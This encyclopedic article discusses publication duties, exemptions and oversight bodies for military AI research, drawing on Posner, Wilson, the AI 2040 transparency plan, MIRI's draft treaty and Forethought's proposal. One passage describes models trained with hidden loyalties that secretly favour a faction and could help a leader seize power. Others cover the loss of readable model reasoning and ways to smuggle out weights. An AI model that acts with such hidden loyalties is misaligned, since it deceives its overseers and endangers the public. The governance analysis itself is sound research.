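# Publication requirements and oversight bodies for military and covert state-linked AI development

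## What the schemes would require, and of whom

In AI governance, a publication requirement is a binding duty on research groups to disclose specified results at set intervals. Some writers propose a requirement that would cover every AI research group, including those inside armed forces and intelligence agencies. They pair it with an oversight body, a national or international institution with authority to see unpublished research and to approve, limit or stop it. A group that wanted to keep a result secret would apply to this body for an exemption, normally for a limited time.

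A defence ministry today decides, under its own government's secrecy rules, what outsiders may learn about its research. Under a publication requirement, the ministry would have to publish its research unless someone outside the ministry agreed that it could be withheld. The US Atomic Energy Act takes the opposite approach, classifying nuclear weapon design information by default. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists this "born secret" doctrine among the precedents for controlling the spread of AI ideas.

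The case for a duty to publish starts from how few people would otherwise know about the work. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay, discusses companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It predicts that a few dozen people will have the job of judging whether such a system is trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously. In a military laboratory, security clearances would probably reduce these numbers further and select people by criteria that have little to do with skill at spotting a flawed model. The obvious drawback of publishing is that rivals can read the publications too.

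### Classified work and covert work

Military AI development is work that armed forces carry out or commission. State-linked development is broader and includes anything a government runs, funds or directs, even if private contractors do the work. The same company can therefore do both state-linked and purely commercial work. A covert project is one whose sponsors hide its existence or purpose from people entitled to know of it under a law or an agreement.

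Secret military research need not be covert in this sense. A classified laboratory can have a budget line, a director who answers to ministers, and a committee of legislators cleared to question that director. Even US special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than their secrecy level alone would require, can have cleared overseers. A laboratory can also be covert to some observers but not others. If a state tells its parliament about a site but omits it from its declaration (its own statement of facilities and activities under an agreement), the site is covert to foreign inspectors.

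An overseer's options depend on whether it knows a project exists. Scher, who studies how governments could check compliance with an international halt on some AI research, distinguishes organisations that verifiers know about from secret national projects they may not even suspect exist. Verifiers can send auditors to a known organisation, read its code and request its records. With a secret project, they depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews until it is found.

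Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to find covert projects. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports several authors' view that a state could develop AGI unnoticed far more easily than nuclear weapons, but adds that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Both points still hold, because training a leading model takes conspicuous amounts of hardware but much of the research behind it does not.

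### What there is to disclose

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. They choose a design, usually a large network of simple mathematical operations, and collect a large amount of data, such as text, images, sensor readings and records of tasks done well. A training procedure then compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The developers repeat this step an enormous number of times on specialised chips. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. Compute usually means the chips and their running time. Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to design or train a better model.

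Publication would give away something different in each case.

| Ingredient | What an outsider would learn | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The size of the effort and perhaps its location | Estimate the programme's pace, or target the site |
| Data | What the model learned from, and so often its purpose | Infer which sensors or intelligence sources the ministry has |
| Algorithmic insight | Why the model outperforms earlier ones | Train a better model on its own chips |
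| Weights | Everything the model can do | Run the model at once and search it for weaknesses |

A laboratory can at least try to lock up model weights, which are large files, but algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario built around a US-Chinese deal on AI safety, describes algorithmic progress as "often memorizable", and its most open option is to publish code and algorithms while keeping the weights inside guarded data centres. Developing new insights can also take little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which fit in one server.

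A laboratory can also disclose its goals, its capabilities and how it is governed. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, divides openness into several dimensions, each a matter of degree. He judges openness about safety techniques plainly good, provided it does not lead to openness in the other areas, and generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. He finds that openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify a race, and that openness about science and source code could leave the leading developer unable to slow down. Bostrom was writing about AI developers in general, though he did remark that open-source code for autonomous weapons seemed undesirable and that he knew of nobody calling for it. The order may differ for a ministry, because its goals for a model can be part of its war plans, while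 a company loses little by publishing its goals.

### The design questions

Anyone drafting a scheme has to decide who must publish, what, how often and to whom. They also have to decide who grants exemptions, who checks compliance, and what happens to a group that breaks the rules.

The broadest rule would apply to everybody. A narrower rule would set a threshold. A compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary laboratories would miss much of the small-scale research that Scher describes, although inspectors could check compliance by counting chips. Counting the relevant people is no easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts are able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for the relevant AI researchers, within a range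 that reaches tens of millions if it includes every software engineer.

The list of things to publish can draw on any of the dimensions above, and it affects the timetable, because a full account of a method takes longer to report than test scores. *Training AGI in Secret* guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement. If that is right, companies would often announce their capabilities before a yearly duty required them to, but the duty would still reveal the capabilities of a ministry that announces nothing. The essay also suggests that a developer start posting its best internal results once its models reach a given benchmark score.

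Some people want auditors to examine AI systems and keep the details from the public, so that malicious groups learn nothing useful. *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* rejects this, arguing that the stakes are too high to trust any small group and citing the many regulators that have come to serve the industries they regulate. *total research transparency would be nice* adds that researchers at competing companies have the best expertise and incentives for spotting a violation. Relying on competitors works badly for armed forces, whose competitors are potential enemies. Inspection by foreign states runs into what arms-control scholars call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose a state's military weaknesses.

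A scheme that allows exemptions must settle how independent the body granting them should be from the organization requesting them. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, which addresses AI companies, recommends review boards drawn from a company's own safety and security teams. Under the same arrangement, a ministry would rule on its own requests. Sotala and Yampolskiy collect proposals for more independent reviewers, ranging from boards like those that vet medical research at universities to a US federal board and an expert body under a treaty. However, a ministry will show less to reviewers it does not control.

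Verification means having others check that a group's reports are correct and complete. The least demanding method in Scher's catalogue is a periodic statement from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden work is under way. Scher expects this method to fail against a highly competent adversary, which a military laboratory acting under orders could well be. Records provided on request give better evidence, and resident auditors provide better evidence still. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

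Penalties are harder to apply when the offender is part of the state, because fining a ministry only moves public money from one account to another. Personal liability looks more promising. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, another of Scher's precedents, makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports each quarter and sets criminal penalties for false statements. But personal liability would not restrain a government that ordered the breach itself, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single nation's refusal to cooperate might be enough to cause catastrophe.

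### An invented case

In an invented example, a defence ministry runs a laboratory of eighty researchers, and national law requires it to publish a report every six months. The next report should describe a new training method and give the laboratory's scores on a set of planning tests. The method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, partly because the model works through problems in internal numbers instead of written steps that a person can read. The ministry offers to publish the scores but asks to withhold the method for two years.

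Its argument is that a rival foreign laboratory with 10,000 chips could use the method to do what previously took 20,000. The oversight body should take that seriously, but it should also consider that nothing in the method is specifically military. Bostrom observes that the techniques produced by basic AI research generally serve a very wide range of tasks. Hospitals and universities would also benefit from this one.

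The body then has to consider how long the secret would last. *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 47% of algorithmic progress would leak from a guarded site whose researchers come and go, and about 14% from one they are not allowed to leave. It calls these figures very rough and says they do not come from security experts, so they are weak evidence. Still, eighty people who go home every evening resemble the leakier arrangement, and another group may find the method independently, so two years of permitted secrecy could give much less than two years of advantage.

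The best argument for disclosure is that the models' reasoning is unreadable. *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that many AI researchers think being able to read a model's reasoning helps with safety, and a ministry that fielded models without readable reasoning would deprive its own commanders of one way to check them. Outsiders can learn that the reasoning is unreadable without learning how the models were built. But a rival who hears that the saving is possible, and roughly what it cost, knows where to direct its own research.

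To judge any of this, the body needs the code and the experiment logs as well as the ministry's letter, because a saving measured on small models may shrink on large ones. Scher cites research in which several of the most consequential innovations gave different benefits at different scales. The body also needs test results for the finished model, the names of the people who know the method, the ministry's plans for using it, and an account of how the laboratory used all its chips for six months. Without that account, even a careful review could miss a second method that the laboratory left out of its report. The body also needs staff who can understand this material, many of whom will have worked for the ministry or its contractors.

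A sensible ruling might let the ministry keep its method secret for one year but require it to disclose immediately the test scores and the fact that the model's reasoning is no longer readable. The ministry would also have to let a few outside specialists with security clearance study the model, and place the full method in a private time-stamped repository, as *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends for companies. Officials could then compare what the laboratory knew on a given date with what it reported.

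No ruling can remove the body's bias toward granting exemptions, because officials can end a mistaken exemption the next year but can never undo a mistaken publication. Officials who face that choice twice a year, and who would be blamed for helping an enemy, will tend to grant what the ministry asks, and this could leave little of the duty to publish. An expiry date on exemptions helps only if the ministry must argue its case afresh each time. The procedure also misses any laboratory the ministry never declared, because nobody there files a report or asks for an exemption.

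### No such regime exists

No state or treaty imposes a scheme of this kind on military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which set up an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, limits both to the non-military domain. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, but this restates existing obligations and does not create a duty to publish. The scope clause of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Article 2*, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it covers a private contractor as well as the ministry that hired it. *Recital 24* of the Act bases the military exclusion on the EU treaty's protection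 of national responsibilities and on the special character of defence policy.

Governments have struggled to agree even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject. A week of UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a deal. Opening military research to outside readers would be a larger concession from the same governments.

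The evidence on whether a scheme would work is indirect. Designs on paper show whether a scheme's parts fit together, and arguments and formal models address how openness might affect an AI race. The history of nuclear weapons, biological defence and cryptography shows how states behaved when others asked them to reveal or restrict research. There is also evidence in the records of existing overseers of classified programmes, and of AI companies that report periodically and admit outside assessors.

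Some technical studies address how to detect undeclared laboratories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware and finds that their methods for finding hidden facilities overlap heavily, with six including satellite surveillance and five including protections for whistleblowers. This overlap is weak evidence that the measures would work, and the comparison does not show whether they would still work once smaller amounts of compute, in more hands, were enough to break an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a related difficulty, that training spread over many small clusters is becoming more successful, and suggests that whistleblower programmes could remain effective in such cases.

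## The proposals in detail

The earliest proposals for overseeing dangerous research would have given an official body the power to stop a project, and dealt with publication only in passing. Detailed designs for opening AI research to outsiders came much later, as did two rival approaches, one that bans the riskiest research and one that assigns it to a group of governments.

### Early boards and treaties

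Richard Posner, an American judge, proposed a review board in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about asteroid strikes, physics accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it as a federal catastrophic risks assessment board. By law, it would review scientific projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. This power to stop projects is separate from any requirement to publish their results.

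A board like this needs a way to decide which risks are undue, and Posner favoured cost-benefit analysis. *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of the book, goes through Posner's figures for a particle collider at Brookhaven, a US laboratory, that could in theory create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, or about $400 million over ten years after subtracting its costs. He valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion and gave it a probability of one in 10 million a year. After discounting for time, the expected loss over the collider's life was about $500 million, so the collider failed the test because this loss exceeded its net benefits by about $100 million.

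Parson showed how easily the answer changes. A safety assessment by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the upper bound on the probability at one in 500 million a year. At that probability, the expected loss falls to about $10 million and the collider passes. If the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider fails even if the risk is ignored. Parson expected such decisions to depend on a conflict between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and thought officials might construct the figures afterwards. A board reviewing a secret military project would be in a worse position, because the ministry would supply both the estimate of the benefits and most of the evidence about the risk.

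Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, called in 2005 for international regulation to ensure that AGI systems would value the long-term well-being of humans, though Sotala and Yampolskiy note that he gave little detail. In 2008 he also suggested developing AGI by open-source methods, in which programmers publish their code for anyone to inspect and reuse. Goertzel and Pitt wanted open-source development instead of regulation, whereas Hibbard wanted both. His combination is the closest early proposal to a publication requirement with an oversight body, but Sotala and Yampolskiy report no method for making an unwilling government publish its code.

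Roman Yampolskiy, one of the survey's authors, proposed boards to assess AI research, modelled on the university boards that review research in medicine and the social sciences. If a project turned out to bear on AGI, the board could supervise it, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it. The board would also encourage work on safety. Reviewers would have more choices than Posner's board had, but they would need to recognise AGI research, and Goertzel and Pitt objected that no clear line separates AGI from narrower systems. A ministry could truthfully describe its software as a tool for planning supply convoys, even if the underlying method would work for almost anything.

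In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (2013), the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a single treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered it possibly the most detailed plan for regulating AGI up to that time. If a body of experts agreed that a line of research gave rise to a "reasonable level of concern", states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson wanted roughly uniform rules, because an accident in the most permissive country could harm all the others.

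Wilson did not trust scientists to assess their own projects. One of his examples was CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which broke down nine days after it started running in 2008. A faulty electrical connection put it out of action for 14 months, and critics said four engineering reviews should have caught the mistake. The accident threatened nobody outside the tunnel, so it is only loosely related to the catastrophes Wilson had in mind. But it shows that insiders can check their own work repeatedly and still miss a basic fault, which is a reason not to let a ministry be the only judge of its own laboratory.

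The treaty would also give the public access to information and set up oversight of scientific publications, two provisions that can conflict. Wilson worried that published research could help someone build a biological weapon, so his oversight would sometimes mean withholding results. A ministry could cite that provision to defend its own secrecy. An article published by the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, considered which organisation might handle such risks. It noted that AI seemed to fall outside the UN Environment Programme's mandate and suggested that a new international body might be the best choice.

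Goertzel and Pitt doubted that any treaty would come in time. They thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement striking enough to convince the public and politicians that AGI was possible. Full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could negotiate a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that rules could fail if researchers privately regarded them as an annoyance and obeyed the letter but not the spirit. They still supported regulation because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not claim to know which kind of regulation would work.

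### The AI 2040 transparency plan

The AI 2040 transparency plan, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more specific about how disclosure would work. It begins with conditions that any arrangement must meet. The American and Chinese governments must each be able to check how the other uses its computing power without relying on trust, model weights must be safe from theft by states, and consumers must keep their access to leading models. The plan then describes four regimes.

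| Regime | What gets out of the research site | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and documentation, to anyone who wants them | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and researchers who come and go | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models, which go only to other guarded sites | About 14% |
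| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | No estimate |

Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors stay on the site and cannot communicate with anyone outside it. The AI Futures Project concedes that outsiders could then no longer meaningfully supervise the work and would have to trust the auditors. Shutdown exposes the fewest technical secrets, because a government would have to declare its computers and admit inspectors but would not have to show anyone its algorithms.

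The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Its design depends on keeping two kinds of data centre separate. Inference data centres run trained models from an approved list. Customers can send any request, but only verified model outputs may leave. Research data centres are for training and experiments, and are riskier because a developer could use them to start a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. Each research data centre is a campus where several companies own and operate their own machines.

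Everything that happens in a research data centre leaves a record in one of two databases. An opaque database holds the model weights and some of the training data and training settings, and no human can look at its contents directly. An internal database holds the rest, including all the code, the prompts people give to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. Researchers on the campus can read the internal database, but people outside have to request what they want. They might ask for an AI to search it and write a short report on one field of research.

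A third database, open to everyone, records what enters and leaves the campus and what researchers do with the machines. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, make sure that every company on the campus keeps the required logs. Anybody can also buy computing time in the research data centre and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

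### Keeping the weights in

If anyone can request any data, somebody will try to smuggle out a model's weights disguised as something else. The AI Futures Project would therefore limit outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second and auction the capacity. The limit works because weights take up far more data than written research. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. Sending them out would take about 23 days even if the thief used the whole channel, and more than six years with only 1% of it. At the full rate, the text of a research paper would take well under a second.

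The protection is weaker for smaller models. A thief using the whole channel could remove a 200-gigabyte model in just over two days. The limit also does not apply to the much faster connection that carries finished weights to the inference data centres, which needs separate protection.

A patient thief might still send out the weights in small pieces, hidden inside ordinary files. Publicly logging everything that leaves makes this riskier, because the thief would have to hide the pieces from everyone who examines the log. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about cheating in general. A company or government that broke the rules might well outwit a small team of overworked auditors, but it could not predict what analyses strangers would run on the logs. However, if the pieces did get past everyone, an accomplice anywhere in the world could collect them from the public log.

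The log would also make findings public. If a company paid to extract a useful finding from the internal database, a free copy would appear online, so the company could not keep it to itself. The AI Futures Project expects that, in practice, the public would see almost all algorithms immediately.

This makes the leak estimate of 67% look low. According to the paper, the true share depends on how much progress comes from ideas that would be visible, such as better model designs, and how much from large datasets, some of which would stay in the opaque database. Filtering reports lowers the estimate by 20 percentage points, and confining the staff lowers it by another 33. If these figures are roughly right, confinement protects more of a laboratory's secrets than filtering does.

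The authors, who are not security experts, invite experts to replace these rough guesses with forecasts that include a time period. The period matters because most ministries could tolerate losing 47% of their progress over ten years, but if they lost it in a month, the security measures would hardly be worthwhile. The authors' main defence against leaks is in any case to slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there are fewer to leak.

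The plan has an important gap, since it names no one to decide which datasets are sensitive enough for the opaque database. It also predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch will dislike total research transparency, partly because governments rarely want to give rivals information that those rivals could use against them.

### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four MIRI staff, contains a complete draft treaty for this purpose. The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

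The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the treaty day to day. In an urgent case, the technical body's director could immediately tighten the limits on training or research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

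The draft treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to give the technical body access to all their code and training data, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years the upper one.

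These limits would soon become outdated if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. A single breakthrough could speed this up. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

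The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research as long as their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do banned research, and states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

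The treaty would make some publications illegal, but it would also force developers to disclose a great deal to officials. Researchers who made a restricted discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel to a national agency, whose reports would go to the international research division. The technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Its director could publish detailed information about tested models only if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

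Scher and colleagues also sketch steps that could lead up to the treaty. In one, the United States and China exchange confidential disclosures every year about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. A defence ministry would probably accept this more readily than publication, although a system's purpose may be what the ministry most wants to hide. The treaty itself also contains a binding reporting duty, but it concerns hardware. Each country would have to update a register of the chip clusters in its declared facilities at least every 90 days.

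Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running, so they concentrated on the training of new ones. That judgement is now dated, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. This is a problem for the draft, since they consider it much harder to check what an existing model is working on than whether someone is training a new one.

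### A joint international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, starts instead from the idea of several governments building AGI together. It models the project on Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

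The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the development. Members would need the project's permission to train any model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept oversight to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project would also have to respect this limit or lose access to all AI-related trade. MIRI would ban training above a thousandth of this limit.

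Members would vote in proportion to their investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If every share carried a vote, the founders' combined 67% would be barely enough to pass a major decision without other members' support. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so the founders' share of the votes would be somewhat larger in practice.

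Forethought worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. Half of the computing power would be on American soil, so the leaders of every founding country would hold kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make this work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

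In this design, governments would monitor one another from inside the project, but the public would have no comparable access. The project would own its research, and the draft treaty does not require it to publish any. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it would build AGI while deciding who else could run large training projects. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority a similar dual role in atomic energy.

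### When a military laboratory asks for an exemption

Suppose again that a ministry's laboratory has found a training method that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, and the ministry wants to keep it secret for two years. None of the three recent designs has a procedure for someone outside the ministry to hear its case for secrecy and set a time limit. Sotala and Yampolskiy report no such procedure in the early proposals either.

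Posner's board would ask only whether the project endangered human survival. If the board was satisfied that it did not, the ministry could keep the method secret indefinitely. It is unclear who would sit on Yampolskiy's boards. Universities appoint their own review boards, but a ministry that did the same would be judging itself. Wilson's experts could declare the method a matter of concern, but the ministry's own government would then have the duty to act. The open-source development Hibbard wanted would make the method public, but only if the ministry chose to take part.

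Of the proposals, total research transparency would be the hardest on the ministry. The AI 2040 plan applies it to all frontier AI projects and contains no clause on military laboratories. If the ministry's laboratory counted as a frontier project, its method would become public as soon as someone asked for it. The ministry might be able to put secret sensor recordings into the opaque database as training data. But its code and the written reasoning of a model practising war plans would go into the internal database, and an outsider could request both.

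The plan is less clear about the everyday use of a finished military model. It requires logs when people use AI for certain dangerous work, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Military planning is not on the list, and anything not listed counts as lower risk. Customers doing lower-risk work can have their records deleted if they use a model somewhat behind the frontier. Read literally, these rules would make a ministry's research public worldwide but let the ministry plan a campaign on an older model without leaving a record.

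Filtered transparency seems more lenient because it allows redactions. Reports need the approval of both governments, so an American ministry could probably keep its method from the public by having its own government refuse. It could not count on keeping the method from China, its main rival, because Chinese auditors would be working inside the site, and the AI Futures Project expects people who come and go to report most of the algorithms to their governments.

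The MIRI draft would produce a similar result in a different way. Scher and colleagues want to restrict the sort of research that could halve the compute needed for general-purpose AI, so the laboratory might not be allowed to do it. If its researchers found such a method by accident and reported it, the report would reach an international division on which China has a representative. The draft allows exceptions to the limits on training, but it has no separate process for exempting military research from the ban.

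Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. As a concession, they suggest that sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. They still insist on verifying that nobody uses these sites for prohibited work, but they do not specify which checks would be enough. They also warn that other countries may see the lighter treatment as unfair. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion by Carl Shulman to use AI inspectors that could see everything but report only violations, which would help if both sides trusted the inspectors.

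A country that suspected a hidden military laboratory could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. Since the United States and China both sit on the council, either could block an inspection of its own laboratory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services. If they found credible evidence of a violation, the treaty would let that country act on its own, normally with economic sanctions first and with sabotage or military force as a last resort. The council would review any use of force or sabotage but would not have to approve it beforehand.

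Forethought's proposal has no clause on military exemptions. Below 10²⁷ operations, the ministry could use its method without the project's approval and would never have to publish the method. Above that limit, it would need approval. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include approving a member's training run, so a simple majority would be enough unless negotiators added it to the list. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could then approve its own defence department's request, while a British ministry would need American support.

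## Arguments and models on whether openness makes AI safer

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether publishing AI research would make AI safer. Supporters of openness mostly argue that outsiders would catch mistakes that a project's own staff miss. Opponents mostly argue that publication narrows the gap between rivals, and that rivals take more risks when the gap is small. Both could be right, because the same report can help outsiders find mistakes and help rivals catch up.

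### What outsiders could add

Bostrom speculates that outside scrutiny would help research on safety more than research on making AI powerful. A team soon notices if it has overrated its system's abilities, because the system fails at its tasks, but it may not notice that it has overrated the system's safety until there is an accident. Optimism and groupthink about safety can therefore last longer, which leaves outsiders more errors to correct. Bostrom compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists and the flu researchers closest to the work debated whether it was wise.

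Outsiders may also have better motives. Safety benefits everyone, while the rewards of a more powerful system go mainly to its developer, so outsiders might spend a larger share of their effort on safety. Openness could have the opposite effect for an unusually conscientious team, because less careful outsiders would dilute its work. Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are unusually conscientious, whether or not they are. Defence ministries are as likely as other groups to make this mistake.

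In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo expects openness to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and the arguments for their safety. He wants developers to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they still use internally. He also wants them to publish a safety case, a written argument that a system does not endanger people, and to let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission. He accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions, but expects them to hear from a much wider range of critics.

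The multiplier is a guess, and it would be much smaller for a military laboratory. Ten thousand outsiders would very likely include someone working for a foreign government, so a ministry would give far fewer people access to a military model. Even so, if only a dozen people now judge whether a model is trustworthy, adding a hundred reviewers with security clearance would be a large increase.

Kokotajlo also helped write the AI 2040 scenario, so the AI Futures Project's case for transparency is not independent support for his. It does add some arguments, including one about hidden loyalties, which a developer creates by training a model to secretly favour some person or faction. If an army relied on such a model, the model could help one leader seize power. The AI Futures Project argues that total research transparency would practically end this threat, because monitors would track every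 step of training and publish a record that anyone could check. This seems too strong, because the project's own design keeps part of the training data where no human can look at it, and a developer would hide the examples that taught the loyalty there.

Another argument is that sharing methods weakens the motive to race. Many AI companies would regret losing the ability to read their models' reasoning, but each has a reason to study designs that would remove it, in case a competitor does so first. If every company had to share its methods immediately, a company that adopted such a design would give up a safety advantage without gaining a commercial lead, because its competitors could use the design too. The argument holds only if the requirement covers all serious rivals. A ministry that had to publish while its main adversary published nothing would have the same motive to race as before,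 and would also be giving away its discoveries.

The AI Futures Project also expects publication to make regulators less dependent on the companies they regulate. Officials who cannot share secret information have to take technical advice from the developer's own employees, who have a conflict of interest. If the records were public, officials could read competing analyses, and a judge could tell whether a regulator was responding to real evidence or punishing a company it disliked. Legislators who oversee a classified programme are similarly dependent on the ministry that commissioned the model, which supplies most of what they know about it.

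Requiring publication could also discourage some safety research. The AI Futures Project concedes that a company that must publish everything has a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass it, such as searches for cases where its model misbehaves. A ministry would also worry that an enemy could use a published weakness to defeat the system. A duty to publish test results would therefore need to specify which tests a laboratory must run.

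### The case against publishing methods

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that sharing methods narrows the gap between competitors. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more teams can work near the frontier. A team only slightly ahead cannot stop to make its system safe without losing its lead.

He gives two versions of the problem. In the first, the developer has a working AI but needs another six months to design and test the controls. In the second, the controls are ready but make the AI a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept the delay or the slowdown for a while and use the time to negotiate limits with everyone else. In a close race, a careful developer who accepted either would lose the lead to a less careful one. With enough competitors near the frontier, at least one will probably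 be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom's notes include a simple model of how publication could add competitors. Suppose an AI requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each within a year. The researcher has a one in a thousand chance of finding all three, while a group of 100 such researchers is almost certain to find them. If others have already published two of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to one in ten. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of hardware, which would exclude most lone researchers today.

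With many developers, no small group would be likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, partly because developers who copy the same published design may copy the same flaw. He concludes that the political effects of a closer race are probably bad on balance for anyone whose priority is human survival. He thinks the balance could be different for people who care mainly about the current generation, since a closer race makes that generation more likely to share in the benefits.

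Some critics of the AI 2040 plan want governments to restrict the publication and teaching of new learning methods. They fear that researchers who exchange ideas freely will discover a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres ineffective. They would allow only researchers with security clearance to learn advanced methods, and would make it a serious crime to pass them on. They expect this to slow research drastically, which they regard as the main benefit. The MIRI draft treaty's ban on some publications rests on a similar fear.

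Restrictions would not keep an efficient method from the governments that enforced them. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as these critics suggest, both governments would learn of the method and either could run it secretly. Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe. The danger of publishing depends largely on how many discoveries work without large amounts of hardware. Supporters of the AI 2040 plan think that most algorithmic progress is useful only at large scale. If so, few readers of a published method could exploit it. The estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models on very little hardware does not settle the question, because a method discovered on little hardware may still require a lot of hardware to use.

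### Why the type of disclosure matters

Bostrom judges a disclosure by how it affects the gap between rivals and their reasons for racing. Publishing a safety technique helps every developer control its AI without necessarily helping any of them make it more powerful. His condition that nothing else leak with the technique could be hard to meet if the technique works only on one secret design.

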